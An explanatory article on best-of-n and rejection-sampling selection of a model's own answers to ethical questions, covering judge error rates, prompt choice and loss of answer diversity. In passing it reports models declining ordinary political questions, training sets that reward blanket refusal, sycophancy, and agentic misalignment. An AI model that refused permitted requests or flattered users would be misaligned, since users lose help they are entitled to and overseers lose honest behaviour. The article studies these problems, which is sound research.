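# Best-of-n selection and rejection sampling of a model's own answers to ethical and sensitive questions

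## What selection from a model's own answers is, and what it is meant to achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, word their answers differently when asked the same question twice, and sometimes their advice changes too. Developers use this variation by drawing several answers to a prompt, having a judge rate them, keeping the good ones, and often training the model further on those. Nobody has to write example answers by hand. Judging answers to ethical and sensitive questions is harder than judging arithmetic, because the judge has to decide which answer is better when thoughtful people would disagree.

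### One prompt, many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive choices gives the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

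p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model defines a probability distribution over every response it could give to a prompt, whether good, mediocre or bad, and the reply a user sees is a single sample from that distribution.

When a model gives only a verdict, its repeated answers to the same question often agree. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and gave each one to four models three times. GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. The study used a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random the answers are) and allowed only five verdict labels, both of which reduce variation. The verdicts that did change were mostly in morally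 ambiguous cases. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found something similar in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, which ran ten separate sessions per condition on the allocation of scarce medical treatment. A given model often gave its most common answer in most of the sessions. But a verdict label omits most of the differences between two pieces of advice, such as a question about the facts or a warning about a risk that only one of them includes.

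A user who works at a clinic suspects that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and asks a model whether to report it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) includes a similar vignette, in which a doctor who learns of such billing can tell no one, the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. The model might give one of three answers, invented here for illustration. In a blunt answer, it tells the user that fraud is wrong and that the authorities must hear of it today. In an evasive one, it calls this a personal decision with many sides and suggests a lawyer. In a careful one, it asks what the user saw first-hand and whether a coding error could explain it, describes how the compliance office differs from an outside agency, warns about retaliation, and recommends, with reasons, reporting internally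 first if the records support the suspicion. In this example, the model gives the blunt answer six times in ten, the evasive one three times and the careful one once.

The blunt and careful answers agree that the user should report real fraud, and this agreement is realistic. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) covers six models and 1,296 short prompts about reporting strangers, colleagues, friends or relatives for fraud, burglary or assault. When asked whether reporting was right, every model had a median "yes" rate above 0.9. A judge that looked only at the verdict would therefore have very little basis for choosing between answers.

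### The procedure

Selection followed by training is simple in outline. Lambert's textbook on training chat models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as very widely used and poorly documented, with no canonical implementation.

1. Choose prompts, for instance a few thousand questions of the clinic kind.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model, which in this role is the generator. The responses to one prompt form its candidate pool.
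3. Have a judge score or accept each candidate. The judge may be a reward model (a model trained on comparisons to give each response a numerical score), another language model with instructions, a safety classifier, a person, or the generator itself.
4. Keep the candidates that come out best.
5. Fine-tune the model on them, which means adjusting it so that the kept responses become more probable.
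6. Perhaps repeat, with the trained model as the new generator.

Ten sampled answers to the clinic question might include six blunt ones, three evasive ones and one careful one. A good judge keeps the careful one. After training on it and thousands of others like it, the model should give careful answers more often than one time in ten. The developers hope this carries over to questions they didn't sample, such as ones about a falsified lab result or a classmate who cheats.

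Step 4 commonly uses one of two rules. Best-of-n draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, while rejection sampling keeps every response that passes a set test. The results differ when the generator does better on some prompts than on others. Best-of-n always keeps one response per prompt, even if all the candidates are poor. Rejection sampling may keep none for a hard prompt and eight for an easy one, so the standard stays fixed but the training set shifts towards questions the generator already handles well. In a worked example in Lambert, five prompts have four scored responses each. Taking the top response per prompt gives one from each, whereas taking the five highest scores overall, as a pass mark of 0.7 would also do, gives two responses to one prompt and none to another. In an ethical training set, the missing prompts may well be the ones that most needed attention.

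Published papers use "best-of-n" and "rejection sampling" interchangeably, so readers have to check which selection rule the developers applied in each case. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) lists "rejection sampling (best-of-n)" as a single method. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, uses "rejection sampling" for keeping the single best candidate and training on it.

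Selected answers can be shown directly to users or used to train the model. In the first case, the system generates many candidates for each question and shows the user the selected one, without changing the model. Nakano and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, but the system had to generate 64 answers to every question. With training, developers do the extra computation in advance, and the model then generates only one answer per question. However, the model learns to imitate the selected answers, and its own may not be as good.

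The parts of this procedure have different origins. Statisticians used rejection sampling when they could not sample a distribution directly. They drew from a simpler distribution and used a test to decide which draws to keep. The loop of selecting and retraining was used earlier in game playing. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a neural network to imitate a slower search program at the board game Hex, then used the improved network to guide the next search. They called this cycle expert iteration. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied best-of-n to summaries of Reddit posts, and WebGPT applied it to open-ended question answering a year later. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to written reasoning, with a known correct answer as the test.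 Llama 2 made selection and fine-tuning a main stage in training a general chat model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers still use the practice, selecting from responses to real user traffic and rebuilding the training set at each model update.

### What "better than the generator" can mean

Developers want selection to improve more than a model's replies to people with dilemmas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma eliminated agentic misalignment, which is harmful behaviour by a model acting on its own in test scenarios. In separate work, Anthropic had Claude agents devise remedies for alignment failures. Of the methods they proposed for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% trained the model on its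 own non-sycophantic answers. The agents got cleaner examples by altering the model's internal activity as it wrote, so their approach is similar to plain sampling and selection but not quite the same.

A claim that such training makes a model "better than the generator" can mean at least three things, some much more ambitious than others.

The modest claim is that the trained model beats the generator's average answer. In the clinic example, the generator gives the careful answer 10% of the time, so a trained model that gives it 50% of the time has improved. Selection offers this kind of gain most directly. *Llama 2* measures the potential gain as the gap between the highest and the median reward among the samples for a prompt. The gap widens as the number of samples grows, because the maximum rises while the median stays the same. Since the gap is in the reward model's score, it reflects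 a gap in quality only to the extent that the reward model is right.

A stronger claim is that one answer from the trained model beats the best of n answers from the generator. If 10% of the generator's answers are careful, ten draws contain at least one careful answer about 65% of the time, and a perfect judge would always find it. A trained model that answers carefully 50% of the time beats the generator's average but not its best of ten. Anyone with such a judge who can draw ten samples per question would do better to skip the training. Anthony and colleagues make the general point for expert iteration that the gap between the learner and the improved player it copies limits how much the learner can improve in one round. Here, the selected answers correspond to the improved player. To do better than them, the model has to carry what it learned across prompts or go through another round.

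The most ambitious claim is that the trained model gives better answers than any the generator would plausibly produce. Perhaps the best reply to the clinic worker depends on a legal duty to report that binds clinicians in that country, and the generator would not mention that duty in ten thousand draws. The judge could not pick that reply because it would not be in the pool. Selection is therefore limited by coverage, the amount of probability the generator already gives to the desired responses. Zelikman and colleagues found this limit on reasoning problems, where their basic loop stopped making progress because the model had nothing to learn from on problems it never solved.

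What counts as "plausibly" depends on the sampling budget, and training can change it. Suppose a first-rate answer needs five separate considerations, and the model includes each one 30% of the time, independently of the others. All five then appear together about once in 400 samples, so a developer who draws ten will rarely see them all. If training on partly good answers raises each rate to 70%, all five appear in about one answer in six. The model could already write such an answer, but now it does so often. This does not work for the legal duty, which never came up.

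### Why ethical answers differ from mathematics and code

In mathematics the judge can compare the final answer with a known solution, and in programming it can run the code against tests. Ethical questions have no equivalent check. The judge can still check some parts of an answer, such as whether advice about the clinic misstates the law. But once the facts are right, there is no external test of whether the advice was good.

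Judges also disagree, and not only through carelessness. Even for summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on which of two was better just 73% of the time. They warned that where people disagree about the right behaviour, researchers' labels are probably not a suitable gold standard, and that the people affected should have a say. Models also differ from people. Hosseini and colleagues asked both to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a patient who drank, smoked, used drugs or ate badly was responsible for that behaviour. The mean ratings were nearly identical, at 4.42 for people and 4.43 for models. But when asked which patient should get a kidney, most people chose the less culpable one, while the models tended to leave it to chance. A judge that shared the majority human view would therefore keep opposite answers from the same pool to a judge that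 shared the models' view, and each would have a defensible reason.

Some of the disagreement reflects differences in circumstances. Reporting fraud to the compliance office is sound advice where such offices work, but it may be dangerous where the office answers to the person committing the fraud. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, had six models rate moral scenarios in nine languages. Ratings varied more across languages when a scenario depended on institutions without naming them than when it concerned purely private conduct. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the main preregistered comparison, between ambiguous and explicit wording, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Still, a judge with one fixed idea of how workplaces function will reward advice that suits some users and fails others.

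STaR treats a correct final answer as evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. But on the clinic question, a filter that accepted every response ending in "report it" would pass six blunt answers for every careful one, and the training set would be mostly blunt. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, 75% compared them with a reference answer, and only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference.

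A judge can grade the reasons instead. *MoReBench* (2025) has 1,000 moral scenarios, each with at least 20 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, such as whether a response notices a particular stakeholder or explains how it weighs two duties against each other. To check that the criteria did not favour one conclusion, experts wrote strong essays for opposite verdicts on 30 of the cases. The two sets of essays scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance. A test on 30 cases could miss a modest bias, but the result suggests that a judge can reward good reasoning without favouring a particular conclusion. The benchmark also indicates where selection could improve answers. Models from 2025 met roughly four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing considerations logically.

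The case for selection assumes that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one. Snoswell and colleagues apply this assumption to ethics, arguing that models understand moral concepts better than they act on them, so a good judge of moral reasoning could train a better generator. I find no proof that the assumption holds for moral questions, since it comes from problems whose solutions can be checked.

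For the clinic question it seems likely, since most people could tell the careful answer from the evasive one even if they could not write the careful one themselves. It is less obvious when the judge does not account for retaliation and so gives no credit for a warning about it.

Selecting answers with a poor judge can harm a model as well as waste effort. In tests reported in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers sampled answers from models they had deliberately given flaws, selected among the answers with an independent, publicly available reward model, and fine-tuned on the winners. Whether misalignment decreased depended on which flawed model they started from. The paper recommends auditing this kind of selection as a change to a model's alignment, even when the developers only meant to make the model more capable.

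## Choosing prompts and sampling candidates that differ in quality

Selection helps only when the candidates differ in quality, so developers look for prompts that the generator answers well in some samples and badly in others. If the ten answers to the clinic question are all careful or all evasive, a perfect judge will keep the same kind of answer as a poor one.

### Opportunity and the judge's ability

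Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*. In their system, a model revises its own draft and a judge decides which version to return. The formula holds for any fixed set of response pairs in which each response is either adequate or inadequate.

Let q be the share of pairs in which exactly one response is adequate. Let a be the probability that the judge picks the adequate response in such a pair, and let J = 2a − 1. A judge that flips a coin has J = 0, and a perfect judge has J = 1. Replacing a judge that scores J with one that scores J′ changes the share of adequate selections by

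gain = (q / 2) · (J′ − J)

When both responses are adequate, or neither is, the two judges do equally well. In the remaining pairs, a judge picks the adequate response with probability (1 + J)/2, so the new judge raises that probability by (J′ − J)/2. These pairs make up a share q of the total, so the overall gain is q(J′ − J)/2, which is zero when q is zero.

The clinic generator gives a careful answer one time in ten. If only careful answers count as adequate, two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A judge that is right on 80% of the differing pairs has J = 0.6, so it gains 0.09 × 0.6, or 5.4 percentage points, over a random choice. The share of careful answers rises from 10% to 15.4%. The same calculation for other prompts gives:

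| Generator's adequate answers | Pairs that differ (q) | Gain with an 80% judge | Gain with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 1.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 10% | 0.18 | 5.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 50% | 0.50 | 15.0 points | 25.0 points |
| 90% | 0.18 | 5.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 80% judge improves results more on a prompt the generator gets right half the time than a perfect judge does on the clinic question. For a developer with a decent judge, finding better prompts may take less effort than improving the judge.

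The formula accounts for how often candidates differ in quality but not by how much, which matters too because real answers are good or bad by degrees. The value of q is also specific to one generator and changes when training changes the model.

### Finding useful prompts

A developer can estimate q by sampling a few responses to each prompt, say eight, and having the judge mark each one as adequate or not. If k of m responses pass, the share of pairs that differ is 2k(m − k) / (m(m − 1)). With eight responses, this share is 0.25 if one passes, 0.57 if four pass, and zero if none or all pass. The developer keeps the prompts with a high share and drops or reworks the others.

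A small pool of candidates can make a prompt look more or less useful than it is. If a generator answers a prompt carefully 10% of the time, eight draws will include no careful answer about 43% of the time. A developer who drops every such prompt will lose many useful, hard prompts, so it is worth drawing a second batch before dropping one.

Errors by the judge can cause the opposite mistake, making equally good answers seem to differ. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, but the judge mislabels each one with probability 10%. Then on average 18% of the pairs will seem to differ, the same figure as for the clinic question, even though no answer is better than another. Scoring the same responses twice reveals some of this noise. Having a person read a few of the pairs that seem to differ reveals more, including errors that the judge repeats every time.

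If every answer is good, the developer can rework the prompt by adding a complication, for instance that the head of compliance is the suspected colleague's sister. If every answer is bad, it may help to add the missing facts to the question, such as the reporting rules in that country, or to sample with extra instructions.

Rewording the question can also change the answers, sometimes more than resampling does. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put political questions to ten models in matched versions that used different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Among the seven models with downloadable weights, rewording reversed the side a model took in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs and 9.8% of free-text pairs. Across five runs of an identical prompt, those models' answers crossed the neutral midpoint in only about 3% to 4%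 of cases on average, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ slightly. Rewording had less effect on the three closed models, which switched sides in 7.3% of multiple-choice pairs and 1.2% of free-text pairs.

However, the answers moved towards the politics that the wording suggested. A developer who merges answers sampled from several wordings gets more variety, but some of that variety comes from the model agreeing with whoever seems to be asking. The judge should then check whether an answer would also serve a user who had phrased the question with the opposite slant.

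### Harmless look-alikes

Even when the candidates in each pool vary widely, training on a poorly chosen prompt set can lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. Suppose every prompt asks for help with wrongdoing, such as insurance fraud. The generator refuses some of the time, the judge keeps the refusals, and the model trains on them. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on this set. The set has no examples that distinguish requests for help with fraud from other messages about insurers and false bills, such as one from a clinic worker who wants to report the fraud.

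Developers can avoid rewarding a model for refusing everything by adding harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as questions about how auditors detect false billing or how to report it anonymously. On these prompts, the judge has to reject refusals and keep useful answers. If they make up half the set, a model that refuses everything gets only half the maximum score.

Prompts whose candidates are all good are normally dropped, but harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should be kept. All eight sampled answers to such a prompt may be helpful, in which case choosing among them adds nothing. They still belong in the training set, which would otherwise consist mostly of refusals.

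Models sometimes decline ordinary questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave models an invented user biography followed by a question from a national election survey. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 17.9% of these prompts, and 72% of those about abortion, while GPT-6 Luna declined 2.4% overall. Some of these refusals may be intended, since a developer might not want a model to give an opinion on abortion. Llama 4 Scout's behaviour is harder to defend, because it declined 13.5% of the time when the biography described a conservative and 3.1% when it described a liberal. A good set of look-alikes therefore varies the person asking as well as the subject.

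### How similar the candidates are

Even well-chosen prompts may produce a pool of near-copies, because training on human preferences tends to make a model's answers less varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that a model trained only to maximise reward can do so by putting all the probability on the single highest-scoring response. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but a strong penalty also preserves the original model's faults.

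In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the narrowing on open-ended requests. They sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests and compared them using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to a request was above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

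These figures probably overstate the problem. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same request. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Embeddings are a poor guide for selection in any case, because two answers to the clinic worker could share nearly every sentence even if only one warned about retaliation.

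Studies that directly compare verdicts and reasons on moral questions also find narrow answers. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas with many human judgments of each, and asked models for the same number of judgments. When people were about equally divided, even the best models often gave one dominant verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. The models' reasons were also narrow. Ten values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the ten values people mentioned most.

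Using several models as generators adds less variety than one might expect. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' answers to 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another on 91.2% of verdicts, slightly more than the 88.1% among human annotators. The difference was larger for the principles they cited when judging everyday actions, where overlap was 0.687 among the models and 0.420 among people, on a scale where 1 means identical selections.

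Political answers are less uniform, at least on particular disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found, for example, that only DeepSeek and Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands. Generating candidates with several different models could help on such topics. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), though, most models had similar overall leanings, with seven of eight scoring between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok was the exception.

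Training data seems to influence the stage of training at which models lose variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training, drawing 16 responses per prompt. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished ones. One line of models, which learned from the written reasoning of two teacher models, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning alone. Its loss reached 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and contested subjects. The other line, trained on broader data, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23 percentage points in direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

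A developer could therefore sample from an earlier version of the model, but how much this helps depends on the model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found strong convergence straight after supervised fine-tuning, and signs of it in base models under some prompts. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers vary more than they should, and that fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

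A model's answers can become less varied because it gives fewer wrong ones. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate this effect from a loss of variety among correct answers. When they compared only correct answers, 83.4% of the lost variety was still missing on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 38% on a programming test. If a model's answers to an ethical question are all similar, it may have stopped giving bad advice or it may be giving the same mediocre advice every time, and someone has to read the answers to find out.

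### Raising the temperature

The simplest way to get more varied samples is to raise the temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

p_T(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / Σ p(other token)^(1/T), with the sum taken over all tokens

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values favour the likeliest token, and higher ones even out the odds.

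Raising the temperature makes good but unusual words more likely, and nonsense too. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, two sensible next words have probabilities of 90% and 9.5%, and 50,000 senseless ones share the remaining 0.5% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the senseless words have a combined probability of about 49%, and at 2, about 93%. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) describes earlier work in which improbable tokens spoiled text even at a temperature of 1. The usual remedy is to exclude the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 0.9.

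High temperature can also cause errors that are less obvious than nonsense. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) traced the loss of accuracy in mathematical reasoning to wrong choices at a few sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to predict the risk at each token, and used high temperature only where the risk was low. In advice to the clinic worker, a sensitive position might be the word that states whether the law protects people who report fraud.

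Incoherent candidates also distort the estimate of q. Suppose a generator answers a prompt well every time, and a higher temperature ruins a fifth of its answers. The share of pairs that differ in quality rises from zero to 0.32, so the prompt looks useful. But selection only removes damage that the higher temperature caused, and even a perfect judge choosing between two samples gets a good answer 96% of the time, down from 100%.

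A higher temperature does not reliably produce different ideas. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one, and 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on everyday requests at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. It checked whether four samples included answers reflecting traditional values, such as religious belief, and survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security. Coverage did not rise steadily with temperature. Even at a temperature of 1, 60% to 80% of the sets of four contained no traditional answer or no survival answer. A temperature near 1 with top-p sampling is a sensible starting point, but a developer who needs more variety should try methods other than raising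 the temperature.

### Asking for different answers

Zhang and colleagues got much more variety by asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values in a single reply. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither kind of value. The narrowness was therefore mostly in what the models wrote by default. Models trained on preferences among responses generated this way also learned all four kinds of value better than models trained on independent samples from the 21 models.

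Earlier work found a similar mismatch in tuned models, which can describe the correct distribution but tend to give the same answer each time they are asked for a random draw. *Sample What You Say* (2026) addresses this by training models to sample from the distribution they state, using a reward computed over groups of samples.

For moral questions, Russo and colleagues added a different set of values to the prompt for each sample, drawing values in proportion to how often people mention them on that topic. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and increased the variety of values by 13.1%. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model reasoning in a mixture of languages at temperature 1 produced about as much variety as it did when reasoning in English at temperature 2.

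All of these methods increase variety, but a pool of answers can reflect many values and still have a q of zero. For example, a religious answer and a secular one to a grieving user may be equally kind and useful.

### When candidates differ in view and not in quality

A woman might ask whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes so that she can keep her job. Two answers could both be honest, well informed and considerate, but one gives more weight to her duty to him and the other to her own life. Best-of-n will still keep only one of them, and if the judge tends to prefer one view, the training set will contain more answers that favor it.

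The formula from Xu and colleagues applies here too, with "favours the care home" in place of "is adequate". Suppose half the generator's answers favour the care home and the judge picks the care-home answer in 60% of mixed pairs. Then q is 0.5, J is 0.2, and one round of choosing between two samples raises the share of care-home answers from 50% to 55%. If each trained model reproduced its training set exactly and became the next generator, ten rounds would raise the share to 89%, without anyone having decided that the model should favour care homes.

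Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested what happens when training always favours one side. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism or collectivism, and they fine-tuned three models towards one end. Early in training, the models already chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. The preference carried over to questions about work and family life, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

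The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested value. The ability to take the other side lasted longer in free text than in multiple choice, but it declined in both. Fine-tuning the models only to recognise which answer fits which value restored much of this ability and mostly left their default view unchanged. Selection by a slightly biased judge should narrow a model more slowly, because it gives a much weaker signal than training in which every example favours the same view. But a developer who checks only the model's default answers would miss a decline in its ability to take the other side.

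A judge with a political leaning can also affect tone. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) compares how models trained on the preferences of Democrats and of Republicans respond to personal conflicts posted on Reddit. In one case, the Democrat-trained model questioned a father's decision but affirmed that he was a concerned parent. The Republican-trained model agreed with him, but in a cooler tone.

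A developer can label each candidate with the view it takes and select within each view, so that selection doesn't settle such questions by accident. If seven of ten answers favour the care home and three oppose it, the judge picks the best of the seven and the best of the three, and the model trains on both. Dierking and colleagues propose a similar method for reinforcement learning. The developer sets what share of answers should take each view, and training maximises reward while keeping the model close to those shares. In theory this changes the balance between views without changing which answers training favours within each one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists other options, including showing the user several answers or combining them into a consensus statement.

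Someone still has to choose the shares and decide which differences count as differences of view. One useful test is whether a fair-minded person who rejects an answer's conclusion would still call the answer good advice. Both care-home answers could pass this test, but an answer telling the clinic worker to join in the fraud would fail it, and the judge should reject that answer.

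## Choosing and testing the judge

A judge can reject a good answer or accept a bad one. A developer can replace a rejected good answer by sampling again, but an accepted bad answer becomes a training example. The rates of these two mistakes limit how good the training set can be.

### The limit set by a pass-or-fail judge

Suppose that a share p of the candidates is good, and that the judge accepts good candidates at rate t and bad ones at rate f. Then a share pt of all candidates is both good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and accepted. Nothing else enters the training set, so

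good share among accepted responses = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 30% of candidates are good (p = 0.30), and the judge accepts 90% of good answers (t = 0.90) and 20% of bad ones (f = 0.20). Out of 1,000 candidates, it accepts 270 of the 300 good answers and 140 of the 700 bad ones, so about 66% of the training set is good. If the developer cuts f to 0.05, the judge accepts only 35 bad answers, and the good share rises to about 89%. Raising t to 1.00 and leaving f at 0.20 would raise the good share only to about 68%. With candidates like these, a developer should work on reducing false acceptances first.

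t and f affect the good share only through their ratio, because judging multiplies the odds that an answer is good by t/f. A very strict judge that accepts 9% of good answers and 1% of bad ones therefore produces a higher good share (79%) than one that accepts 90% and 20%, but it keeps only a tenth as many good answers from the same number of samples.

The starting share matters too. With t fixed at 0.90, the formula gives:

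| Good candidates (p) | Good share if f = 0.20 | Good share if f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 66% | 89% |
| 60% | 87% | 96% |

The clinic question, with one careful answer in ten, is in the top row. A judge that looks respectable on paper would fill two-thirds of its training set with bad answers. Sampling more candidates doesn't help, since the number of candidates does not appear in the formula. (Best-of-n is different. There, drawing more candidates does change what the judge keeps, and selecting too hard on an imperfect judge can lower true quality, which is called over-optimization.)

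An average f can hide errors concentrated in one kind of bad answer. Suppose that 100 of the 700 bad answers are fluent advice that leaves out the risk of retaliation, and that the judge always accepts them. It accepts only 5% of the other 600, which is 30 answers. Its overall f is 0.19, about the same as before, and the good share is 67.5%. But advice that leaves out the risk has gone from 10% of the candidates to 25% of the training set, so training would make this fault more common.

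If the judge still missed this fault but was right about every other answer, it would accept 300 good answers and the same 100 faulty ones, so only 75% of the accepted answers would be good. Running the judge twice does not help, because the same 100 pass both times. A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. Two judges with t = 0.90 and f = 0.20 whose errors were fully independent would both accept 243 good answers and 28 bad ones, so about 90% of the answers that passed both would be good.

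### What each kind of judge can detect

A reward model takes little compute to run and gives every response a numerical score, which makes ranking easy. But it doesn't explain its scores, and it learns whatever pattern explains the comparisons it was trained on, even if that pattern is unwanted. Anthropic has reported a failed attempt to filter training responses with a reward model.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested how such patterns reach the trained model. They used judges to pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then fine-tuned a model on those answers. In one task, the model recommended one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to people whose descriptions differed only in name and pronouns. The researchers flipped some preference labels to favour the gender stereotype. Ordinary reward models trained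 on those labels passed the bias on to the fine-tuned model, which also recommended films by stereotype, although its training data included no films.

As an alternative, the researchers tested a rubric. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers derived 329 criteria from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude and used 89. The rubric passed on far less of the bias because no criterion recorded which gender a recommendation favoured. A developer can also read and change the weights. In one case the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages, and the researchers could see this and correct it.

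Simpler prompted judges get a short list of written principles. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 in this role with 50 paid participants. When asked whether a response violated a principle, the model agreed with people 89% of the time on one set of principles and 81% on another. People agreed with one another 85% and 80% of the time. For clear violations of a stated rule, the prompted judge was about as reliable as another person. But such a judge has no instruction to look for anything the principles leave out, so a list that never mentions retaliation makes the fault described above more likely.

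Safety classifiers flag responses that fall into listed categories of harm, such as instructions for a crime. On the clinic question, a classifier would probably accept the blunt, evasive and careful answers alike, so t and f would both equal 1 and the share of careful answers would stay at 10%. Such a classifier makes sense as an extra filter alongside a quality judge, but it can't replace one.

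Human judges can recognise considerations that nobody wrote down, especially if they know the field. They are also slow and expensive, and non-experts may reward polished writing. Research by Aharoni and colleagues, cited in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found that people rated models' advice on real moral dilemmas above that of professional ethicists. The models' advice may have been better, but a fluent style would produce the same ratings.

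The model that generated the answers is the most convenient judge, but it also seems the least independent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improving systems learn from, with formal proof checkers first and a model's unaided assessment of its own work last. Systems that learned from higher-ranked signals tended to show more improvement.

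All of these judges have trouble with faults that do not show in a single response. An answer that agrees with the user may be sycophantic, or the user may be right. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the grader compare each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. A developer who wants to filter out sycophancy has to generate these responses in addition to the original ten.

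### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a general measure of what a judge adds. The judge's score determines a weight for each response. Multiplying the generator's probability of each response by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives a new distribution. The generation-verification gap is

gap = average quality after reweighting − average quality before

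A pass-or-fail judge gives accepted responses a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. If good answers score 1 and bad ones score 0, the gap is the accepted-share formula minus p. In the worked example, the gap is 36 percentage points when f is 0.20 and 59 when f is 0.05. The gap is positive whenever t exceeds f and p is strictly between 0 and 1. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the improvement that was still possible. For the judge with f = 0.20, that is 0.36 out of 0.70, or about half.

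Song and colleagues measured the gap on models from 2023 and 2024 that judged their own answers, with 128 answers per question. On school mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from judging themselves. With some judging prompts, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training. When one model judged another, the gap was wider with a stronger judge and narrower with a stronger generator, whose errors were harder to find.

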